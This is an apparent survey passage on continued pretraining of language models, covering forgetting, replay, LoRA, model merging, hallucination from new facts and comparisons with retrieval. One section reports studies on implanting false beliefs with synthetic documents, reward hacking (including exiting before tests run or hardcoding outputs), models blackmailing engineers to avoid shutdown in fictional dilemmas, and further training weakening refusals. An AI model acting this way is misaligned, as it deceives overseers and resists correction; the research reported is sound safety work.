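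A model's abilities often fall at the start of a run and then recover. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its average score on four medical tests dropped during the first 5 billion, then rose above its starting point. Its scores on common-sense tests also fell and recovered, while its perplexity on medical Wikipedia articles improved throughout. A smaller model, Pythia, showed the same dip when trained further on general web text, so the drop doesn't depend on a change of subject.

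Researchers call this dip the stability gap, a term from work on image classifiers. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that the dip occurs in classifiers even when they train on all their old data alongside the new, so replay alone may not remove it.

Guo and colleagues explain the dip by splitting each update into two parts:

update = α × (learning the new text) + (1 − α) × (keeping the old abilities)

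At the start, the learning part is large because the new text is unfamiliar. The keeping part is close to zero because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet, and it grows only after forgetting has raised the loss. The researchers think OpenLLaMA was already learning medicine during the dip but had temporarily become worse at following the instructions in the tests. Their evidence is indirect. Early in the run, the lower layers changed at least 1.35 times as much as the upper layers, which they believe hold task skills.

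They shortened the dip by training on only the 5 billion tokens most similar to a medical reference corpus. They went over these tokens four times and added general text in the same proportions as OpenLLaMA's original training data. The medical average rose from 36.2 to 40.7 after 20 billion tokens in total, compared with 37.4 after a single pass over all 50 billion. With a subset of 1 billion tokens, the model recovered faster but soon overfitted, and with 10 billion the dip returned.

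These scores are a weak measure of medical knowledge, because OpenLLaMA started at chance on three of the four tests. The method also worked less well on Llama 3 8B, whose medical average fell slightly. The researchers suspect this was because they didn't know the composition of its original training data. After fine-tuning on each test's training questions, the model averaged 76.7, compared with 69.8 without continued pretraining, but one test accounts for more than three-quarters of that gain.

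A developer who relies on an early test may therefore abandon a run that would have recovered. Testing several saved copies of the model, including some from late in the run, is safer.

### Replay

Replay mixes general text into the domain corpus, so that the training loss again rises if the model loses a general ability. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) tested replay on Swedish journalism. They cleaned 21.7 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, from 1991 to 2026, and kept 14.6 million, or 8.5 billion tokens. They evaluated the results on six newsroom tasks, including writing headlines, sorting articles by topic and answering general-knowledge quizzes.

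The 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 averaged 39.7 on these tasks before training. Training on the articles alone lowered the average to 37.0. When code, English text and general Swedish text each made up 10% of the training data, the average rose to 41.5. All the runs were equally long, so the model trained with this replay data saw fewer articles.

The evidence for any particular mixture is weaker. Adding only English or only Swedish text gave about 40.0, but adding both gave 39.0, which suggests that one-point differences are mostly noise. The general Swedish text may also have taught the model something useful, since it consistently raised quiz scores and includes Wikipedia, which covers facts that newspapers tend to leave out.

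Replay did not prevent all forgetting. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version for the equivalent of four passes over the mixture with all three kinds of general text. Its average on the newsroom tasks rose from 41.6 to 44.1, and its score on a separate test of facts about Sweden rose from 20.6 to 40.8. But its average on seven general Swedish tests fell from 58.7 to 45.9, and its score on a Swedish version of the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing scores 0, fell from 58.1 to 30.6. The researchers suspect that machine-translated tests like this one measure Swedish ability poorly, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a LoRA version learned at least as much about Sweden and scored 53.3 on the same test.

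Developers rarely have the text on which a model originally trained, so they replay a substitute. Replay text made up about a third of the 200 billion tokens on which Chen and colleagues trained Thomson, an unusually large share. It contained web pages, mathematics, code, text in several languages and a small number of instructions. The rest was Thomson Reuters's own documents and rewrites of them, such as a court opinion turned into a lesson with legal questions, an analysis and a short quiz.

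The quality of the replay text mattered. When DatologyAI, which prepared the corpus, replaced replay text from a public collection with its own selection, the average coding score rose by 5.4 points, the score on PubMedQA (questions about biomedical abstracts) by 7.2, and the score on a yes-or-no reading test by 4.5. These figures compare two kinds of replay, so they don't measure how much replay helps compared with none.

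### LoRA and lower learning rates

A model can also forget less if training changes it less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after training on 20 billion tokens of code, a model's score for general ability was 0.617 with LoRA and 0.545 with full training. With mathematical web pages, the scores were almost the same (0.616 and 0.613), probably because those pages are mostly ordinary English and caused little forgetting with either method.

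Methods that reduce forgetting usually also reduce how much the model learns. In the experiment with invented news articles, LoRA kept Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score at 75.9 and its mathematics score at 43.5, compared with 65.8 and 24.5 after full training. But the LoRA model answered only 35.6% of the questions about the articles correctly, compared with 40.9% after full training. Full training at a lower learning rate did about as well as LoRA, scoring 36.3% on the articles, 76.7 on instructions and 45.2 on mathematics. In this case, LoRA helped by making smaller changes to the model, which a lower learning rate can also do.

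LoRA doesn't always learn less than full training. The 8-billion-parameter Swedish model scored 71.4 on the quizzes with LoRA and 68.9 with full training, and its average on the general Swedish tests fell by 1.3 points with LoRA and 12.9 with full training. In the smaller model, Borggren and colleagues found that full training moved the parameters more than twice as far from their starting values as LoRA did. Four passes of full training may have been too many.

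A theoretical result may help explain why LoRA's benefit varies. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses simplified networks that learn one task and then another. LoRA protects the old task if the network's units haven't yet specialised in it. Once they have, LoRA reuses those units and causes as much forgetting as full training. It is unclear how well this applies to large language models.

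Padmanabhan and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by changing the training target. Their method, called DiSC, keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy reads a document up to a certain point and computes probabilities for the tokens of the next sentence. The model in training sees that sentence without the text before it and has to match those probabilities:

L = KL( P_frozen(sentence | earlier text) ‖ P_new(sentence) )

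The KL divergence is 0 when the model and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the two differ more. To match the frozen copy, the model has to store the content of the earlier text. Because the targets come from the original model, training on them also keeps the model close to its old behaviour.

With DiSC, Qwen2.5-7B answered 44.2% of the questions about the articles correctly, more than after full training, and scored 77.7 on instruction following and 44.3 on mathematics. When each model could lose no more than about 5 points in instruction following, mathematics or coding, DiSC gave the highest score on the new material for all four models. The two corpora had only a few thousand documents each, so these results may not carry over to billions of tokens.

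### Adding layers

Another approach freezes the old parameters and trains new ones. LLaMA-Pro, an earlier method, adds copies of layers at regular intervals and trains only the copies. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) chooses where to add the copies instead of spacing them regularly.

To find the best places, they removed one layer at a time from a model and measured how much its loss on general text rose:

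importance of a layer = loss without it − loss with it

In the Qwen3 models, the early layers mattered most. The researchers duplicated the least important layers and set the output matrices of the copies to zero, so the enlarged model initially gave exactly the same answers as the original. They then trained only the copies, about 15% of the parameters.

Different components of those layers learned at different speeds. For each component, the researchers estimated its importance I to general ability by multiplying each parameter by the gradient of the loss and averaging the results. They then set its learning rate to

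2 × (1 − I) × base rate

A component with an importance score of 0.9 learns at a fifth of the base learning rate, and one with a score of 0.2 learns at 1.6 times the base rate. The researchers recalculated these scores during training.

The table compares ADEPT with other methods on a medical corpus. The general score is MMLU, and the medical score is the average of three tests, two of them in Chinese.

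| Training | Llama 3 8B, general | Llama 3 8B, medical | Qwen3-8B, general | Qwen3-8B, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 46.9 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Full | 59.2 | 62.5 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| Full, with replay | 60.0 | 62.2 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| LoRA | 64.3 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| LLaMA-Pro | 64.2 | 53.7 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| ADEPT | 65.2 | 63.3 | 76.8 | 81.6 |

Full training raised Llama 3's medical score by about 16 points and lowered its general score by 6. LoRA lowered the general score by only 1 point but raised the medical score half as much. ADEPT preserved almost all of the general score and raised the medical score slightly more than full training did, in less than half the time. Replay recovered less than 1 of the 6 lost points, a much weaker result than in the Swedish study.

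Some of the medical gain may come from practice, since the training text included MMedBench, a collection of medical exam questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare ADEPT with model merging. Merging would be harder to combine with ADEPT because the enlarged model no longer has the same set of parameters as the original. Adding layers at regular intervals doesn't seem to help much by itself. In the Swedish study, LLaMA-Pro, which does this, averaged 41.2 and LoRA averaged 41.3.

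### Model merging

Model merging tries to repair the damage after training. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average of each parameter before and after continued pretraining:

merged = (1 − m) × old parameters + m × new parameters

If training moved a parameter from 0.40 to 0.60 and the trained model has a weight of m = 0.3 in the merge, the merged value is 0.46. *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging the original and trained models as a common way to recover general skills, but one that researchers have studied less systematically than other uses of merging.

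A rough calculation suggests why merging in a small share of the new model can be worthwhile. Suppose the general loss is lowest at the old model, the domain loss is lowest at the new model, and each grows with the square of the distance from its lowest point. If the new model's share is m = 0.3, the merged model has 0.3², or 9%, of the new model's increase in general loss and 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its reduction in domain loss. Real losses are less regular, so the actual percentages may differ.

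The Thomson project is the largest test. Chen and colleagues turned to merging because LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs had reduced domain learning about as much as they reduced forgetting.

They then varied three settings together:

- the learning rate, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵
- the amount of text, from 20 to 200 billion tokens
- the merge ratio, from one part new to nine parts old, up to the new model alone

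The researchers multiplied the learning rate by the number of tokens to measure how strongly each run changed the model. By this measure, the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest. They then gave every merged model the same amount of further training. They measured general ability with CapTrack, an evaluation that tracks whether a model can do a task, whether it does so by default, and how it does it (Silverman, *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*).

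Strong training followed by a conservative merge, which kept a smaller share of the new parameters, beat the gentler methods on both domain and general ability. It also beat skipping continued pretraining. Chen and colleagues report the sweep in standardised scores, so it is hard to tell how many benchmark points the better settings gained.

The bowl calculation doesn't explain why merging works better than a weak run, which also ends close to the old parameters. A long run may move the parameters in a better direction because it averages over many more documents. The developers had found that an extra stage of training on long documents could restore the model's ability to handle them, but they dropped it because merging and later training largely did the same. They could also develop their data recipe on base models, since it had similar effects on instruction-tuned models after merging.

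### Merging in other models

In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2026) merged three models that other teams had built by training Llama 3 8B further, one on finance, one on mathematics and one on Japanese. They tested the merged models on 18 financial tasks.

| Model | Specialised model alone | Merged with Llama 3 8B | Best share of the specialised model |
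|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35.9 | 36.5 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 23.9 | 27.4 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 25.3 | 26.0 | 0.8 |

The original Llama 3 8B scored 24.9. The mathematics model had become slightly worse than the original at financial tasks, and the merged model was better than both. The other gains are small, and they are probably inflated because Ueda and colleagues tried nine shares and reported the best. They conclude that merging recovers general knowledge, but their evidence is indirect because they tested only financial tasks.

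Merging the finance and mathematics models raised the score to 38.9. On one question, the finance model misread the table and the mathematics model wrote about something unrelated, but the combined model correctly calculated the change from an investment value of −$46 million to a hypothetical $20 million. Adding the Japanese model lowered the average to 37.8. With two more elaborate merging methods, adding a third model lowered the score by much more.

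Merging doesn't always help. Harmon and colleagues found that mixing in even a small share of the base model made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse. Merging also badly damaged one reasoning model, though it slightly improved another. They suggest that the old and new parameters may have been too far apart. The finance study gives some support to this, since merging improved more on the average of the two models when their parameters were closer. Trying several values of m requires no further training, so a developer can check whether merging works for a particular model. The questions used to choose m should differ from those in the final test.

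Similar arithmetic can give a domain model the ability to follow instructions. Borggren and colleagues subtracted the parameters of the Ministral base model from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference, called an instruct vector, to their Swedish models:

final = adapted base model + (instruction-tuned model − base model)

For a model trained with LoRA, adding the vector gives the same result as attaching the LoRA matrices to the instruction-tuned model, the method that *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* tests. Adding the vector raised the 8-billion-parameter LoRA model's average on the newsroom tasks from 44.5 to 46.0, compared with 43.4 for Ministral's own instruction-tuned version. It lowered the fully trained model's average from 44.1 to 38.6, possibly because that model had moved too far from the one the vector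 was made for, though the researchers aren't sure.

*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) describes merging a clinical model directly with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. One variant interpolates between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which better preserves the overall magnitude of the parameters when the models differ a lot.

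### What Thomson kept and lost

Thomson's final scores show how much general ability the whole process preserved. The middle column gives scores for Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5-397B whose values the developers adjusted but which had no continued pretraining.

| Area | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
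| General abilities, average | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Thomson improved in all three target fields and in general ability on average, but factuality fell by 2.5 points and coding by 4.0. Continued pretraining may not have caused most of this loss, since Snowdon already scored lower than the original model in both. The final scores also reflect preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning. Some of the preference examples were meant to restore abilities that earlier stages had weakened, so the table can't show how much ability the model would have lost from continued pretraining and merging without them.

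## How does it change the model's beliefs and behaviour?

Continued pretraining can make a model wrong about facts it used to get right, or make it bring up new facts where they don't belong. The model can also come to treat false claims in its training text as true, or adopt behaviour that the text only describes. These effects depend mostly on the content of the text, whereas further training of almost any kind may make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The evidence for this drop in refusals comes from fine-tuning, not from training on documents.

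### New facts and hallucination

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 on unfamiliar facts made it hallucinate, meaning present false statements as fact. For each of many short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", they first collected 170 of the model's answers, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and labelled the fact unknown if none was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

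PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its performance on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, and up to then they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The researchers summarised the pattern as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. The formula gives a score of 44.2% for a model that fully learns a set of known facts and 28.6% for one that fully learns a set of unknown facts. Even on questions that PaLM 2 had always answered correctly, accuracy was 98.4% after 50 passes over similarly well-known facts but 55.8% after 50 passes over unknown ones.

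In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same split in newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set held only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. Both studies measure the loss of old facts, which is narrower than a general tendency to make things up.

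Researchers have proposed several causes. Question-answer training rewards the model for always answering, so it may learn to answer even when it doesn't know. The model may also run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts may interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with codes it never fell by more than 4. Names that were partly code fell in between. At 10,000 places, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more realistic. Because the amount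 of answering practice and the number of facts were the same, interference is the best explanation. In simplified form, their account of it is

disturbance to an old fact = learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap between the two names

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A corpus of new drug names that resemble existing ones might therefore damage what the model already knows more than a parts catalogue with arbitrary codes would.

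### Questions and documents

Ordinary documents don't train a model to answer every question, so any harm from that habit should be smaller in continued pretraining. But new facts can interfere with old ones even without the question format. *How do language models learn facts?* reports an experiment in which a 44-million-parameter model learned biographies of invented people, then trained on biographies of new ones. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Replaying the old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Further training on some of the old biographies caused no such loss, so the new content was responsible here too.

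That model had been pretrained only on biographies, but Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a generally pretrained model in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on reworded biographies of 2,000 invented people, then trained it on questions about four attributes: birth year, death year, major and university. In each run, the training questions on one attribute covered only people missing from the pretraining data. The model's accuracy on that attribute for people in the pretraining data averaged 24.9%, compared with 54.0% when all the training questions covered people in that data. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by only about 1.5 points.

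The researchers then repeated the test with continued pretraining, joining the questions and answers into continuous text. The table shows average accuracy on the affected attribute.

| Setting | All facts familiar | One attribute entirely new |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Batches of 1 instead of 16 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| Sequences of 32 tokens instead of 512 | 49.0 | 9.6 |
| Ten times as much text | 71.7 | 8.7 |

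The harm was mild in the original setting and severe in the other three, which all used many more updates. New content caused the damage, and the amount of training determined how severe it was. The training text consisted of questions and answers, so the figures may overstate the harm from prose. A real corpus would also rarely contain only unfamiliar examples of a kind of fact. When Dang and colleagues kept some familiar people in the fine-tuning questions about the affected attribute, accuracy declined gradually and dropped sharply only when unfamiliar people dominated.

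Researchers disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name after learning new facts, and that holding its attention steady reduced the harm. In the small biography model, attention hardly changed, and the researchers attributed the damage to the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training everything. Training only the attention layers did little damage, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

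Two remedies let the model keep learning. Dang and colleagues ended training with familiar facts, which made up 20% of the data, and this almost restored accuracy on the invented people. Mixing the same facts in throughout worked less well. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. LoRA and weight decay, which restrict the parameters instead of the predictions, helped much less.

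### Spillover into unrelated answers

A new fact can also turn up in unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts ranged from plain truths to randomly shuffled words. One was the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

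The researchers inserted one text at a time into ordinary training, either instruction tuning or continued pretraining on Wikipedia. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then gave the model unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and measured

spillover = average of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

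After training on a text about the colour vermilion, one model answered that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Training on a text three times, 20 batches apart, was enough to cause this spillover. Spillover was much weaker across themes, so a text about a colour had little effect on answers about countries or jobs.

The best predictor of spillover was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. In PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread, while others hardly did. The spillover score can make the effect look larger than it is because it measures relative change. A word whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% scores 100, but the model would still use it only once in a hundred answers.

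Because surprise seemed to drive the spillover, Sun and colleagues reworded the texts to lead up to the keyword through intermediate ideas. A reworded vermilion claim, for example, might first describe vermilion as a bright, warm red and then connect it with joy. On the 48 texts with the most spillover, this reduced the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Simple rewording and adding each claim's logical consequences both reduced spillover less.

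The researchers also tried discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates. In PaLM 2, this cut spillover by a median of 96% and had little effect on how well the model learned the text. They don't know why it works.

Few facts in an ordinary domain corpus recur in 20 batches in a row, so spillover is a more realistic risk for synthetic corpora that repeat the same facts in thousands of documents. Researchers have found that, without precautions, models trained on such corpora mention the new facts in reply to unrelated questions.

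### Implanting a false belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning is continued pretraining on documents that a language model has written to support a particular claim. These may be news articles, textbook chapters or research papers, and all of them treat the claim as true. Safety researchers are interested in the method because it could let them control what an AI system believes. It is also a clean way to test how a corpus changes a model's beliefs, because the researchers know exactly which claim they added and that it is false.

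In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they started from a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. A Claude model used this description to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. To limit spillover, the researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. They trained the model with LoRA.

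A model counts as believing a claim here if it behaves as though the claim were true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model about this directly, and also asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

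Models trained on the documents used the claims in these tasks and defended most of them when challenged. Asserting a claim in the system prompt also changed the model's answers, but the model often dropped the claim under pressure. A method that edits individual facts in the parameters failed on most tests. The researchers repeated the experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and found that up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did almost nothing to help it detect the false claims. In one case, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but it still chose 450°F.

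The researchers also trained a probe on the models' internal activations to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, it usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe was trained to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, including true ones implanted the same way. It detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones.

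| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up, and the stricter probe missed every one |
| Earlier event that could have happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up, and the stricter probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up, but the stricter probe detected it |
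| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way when challenged |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the stricter probe detects a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. Synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

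Plausibility was the main factor in whether the model came to believe a claim. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but obvious falsehoods needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one obvious falsehood, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered belief from 80% to 50% with the same amount of training.

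More varied documents made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning. Documents also worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. It made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A model trained on an ordinary corpus may therefore learn an obsolete instruction from an anonymous memo as readily as the current one from an official manual.

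The training also made the model more likely to answer questions about events after its original training data ended. The original Llama declined about half the time, with the explanation that the events were too recent. After training on false documents about those events, it declined 20% of the time. Answering more often would have been reasonable if the documents had been true.

### Conduct learned from descriptions

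Training on documents can change what a model does as well as what it states. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but didn't demonstrate it. This training could make reward hacking more or less common. The content of the documents probably made the difference, since further training alone would not be expected to have both effects. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

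The same approach can improve a model's behaviour. Models from several companies have sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, substantially reduced this kind of behaviour by training a pretrained model on synthetic documents discussing its specification, a written account of how it should behave. The model then went through alignment training, which teaches a model its intended values. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if their documents had discussed different specifications.

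Training on documents doesn't always control what a model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of misconduct begins to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping it would then learn to hack without becoming worse in general. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by making its program quit before the tests ran or by writing in the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment. The results may differ because the specification documents supported the training that followed, whereas these documents conflicted with it.

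A corpus with a political slant may also shift a model's views. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted models' views. The shift was smaller on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected results on a test of gender bias. The training text was dialogue, so slanted documents could have a different effect.

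### Refusals and instruction following

Models learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests late in training, and they can easily lose both skills. In experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, instruction following declined most after training on documents full of new information, but it also declined after training on documents with less. New content therefore accounts for some of the damage, and training on plain documents probably does some harm by itself.

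Evidence on refusals is less direct. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a test in which models that had learned to refuse harmful requests were trained further on the GSM8K maths problems. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, nearly quadrupled in models with standard pretraining but rose only slightly in models whose developers had built safety into the pretraining data. Since the maths problems had nothing to do with harmful requests, the weaker refusals appear to come from further training itself. All the models started with low rates, so even after a fourfold rise they could still refuse most harmful requests.

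*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar result for safety reflections, in which a model assesses whether its text is safe. Further fine-tuning quickly erased this habit if the model had learned it only after pretraining, but it lasted better if the model had also learned it during pretraining. Neither study used a domain corpus, so the size of the effect in continued pretraining is uncertain. It may be larger, because documents give the model no practice at replying, or smaller, because developers can mix in replay.

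Thomson's instruction following improved after preference training and reinforcement learning, which suggests that later training can repair at least some of the damage. A small organisation that trains a downloaded instruction-tuned model on its own documents may skip those stages. It would then need to test refusals separately, because a higher score on domain questions doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

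## When is it worth doing instead of looking documents up?

Continued pretraining is rarely better than retrieval for answering factual questions from documents that a search can find. Retrieval has done better in most direct tests, often by a wide margin. The case for training is stronger when the answers need background knowledge that no single document supplies, or when a small model has to run on an organisation's own machines.

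### Early tests on new facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared continued pretraining with retrieval on Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their three models had finished training. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about the text, on which guessing would score 25%. The researchers continued pretraining one copy of each model on the text and another on ten paraphrases of each passage. The retrieval system searched the same text.

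| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Training on the text | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Training on ten paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Retrieval and training on paraphrases | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval did much better than continued pretraining, and training a model before giving it the passages lowered its score by 4.5 to 6.5 points. The test favored retrieval because each question came from one passage in the search index. The training also used only ten paraphrases, far fewer than the 3,200 rewrites per passage that SPA needed to match open-book accuracy.

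The researchers also tested five academic subjects, including anatomy and prehistory, which the models already knew something about. Retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, usually by a few points. The retrieval scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever number of passages, from one to five, worked best. No single number was consistently best, so a retrieval system needs tuning too.

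### Documents in the prompt

In *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger training method. A larger model wrote questions about each document, and Qwen answered them with the document in its prompt. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen to give the same answers without the document. They chose this method over plain continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict the next token, because it teaches facts better.

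The first test used a separate copy of the model trained on each document, so no search was necessary. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen scored 24.9 without the documents and 73.6 with the right document in its prompt. Training with LoRA gave 64.5, and full training gave 59.8. LoRA did almost as well as the prompted model on IBM support notes (74.3 against 74.7), but scored much lower on calculations from company earnings reports (49.0 against 66.8).

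Training did much worse when a single model had to learn a whole collection, as most organisations would want. Its score fell to 40.0 on the support notes (748,000 tokens) and 13.0 on the earnings reports (392,000 tokens), and both collections were small.

The researchers also tested cartridges, which store a trained, compressed form of a document that the model can load in place of the text. Cartridges averaged 70.6 in the first test and kept working when a search supplied several at once. They still need a search, but the model avoids most of the reading. Their main drawback was a 6% average loss in general ability, mostly in coding.

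### Training and retrieval from the same medical source

In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026) used the same source for continued pretraining and retrieval. They turned the UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, into a graph of 3.4 million concepts joined by 34.2 million relations. For continued pretraining, they wrote the graph out as about 100 million words of text and trained two encoders, BERT and BioBERT, on it. For retrieval, a program found the part of the graph related to a question and added it to the prompt of Llama 3 8B.

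| Model | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50.7 | 66.6 |
| BERT, trained on the graph text | 53.0 | 71.6 |
| BioBERT | 52.8 | 79.7 |
| BioBERT, trained on the graph text | 54.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, with graph retrieval | 54.4 | 80.0 |

Both methods raised a general model's scores by 2 to 5 points, while BioBERT, which had already been trained on billions of words of biomedical text, gained on one test and lost on the other. The results don't show which method is better, because the trained models were a different kind from the one with retrieval. The tests are also small. Llama's five-point gain on BioASQ is seven more correct answers out of 140.

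Klila and colleagues argue that retrieval also has the advantage of letting readers see the evidence. In their example, Llama first answered that the drug ibudilast isn't effective for multiple sclerosis, then changed to the correct answer, yes, after receiving part of the graph. But the graph linked the drug to the disease only because both appear in the same list of terms, which is no evidence that the drug works. A reader could at least see this, whereas a trained model would have given no source to check.

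### Questions that need background knowledge

Retrieval helps less when the answer isn't written down anywhere. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) tested two small Google models, the general Gemma 3 4B and its medical adaptation MedGemma 4B, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The search index held explanations from a different set of medical exam questions.

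| Model | Question only | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

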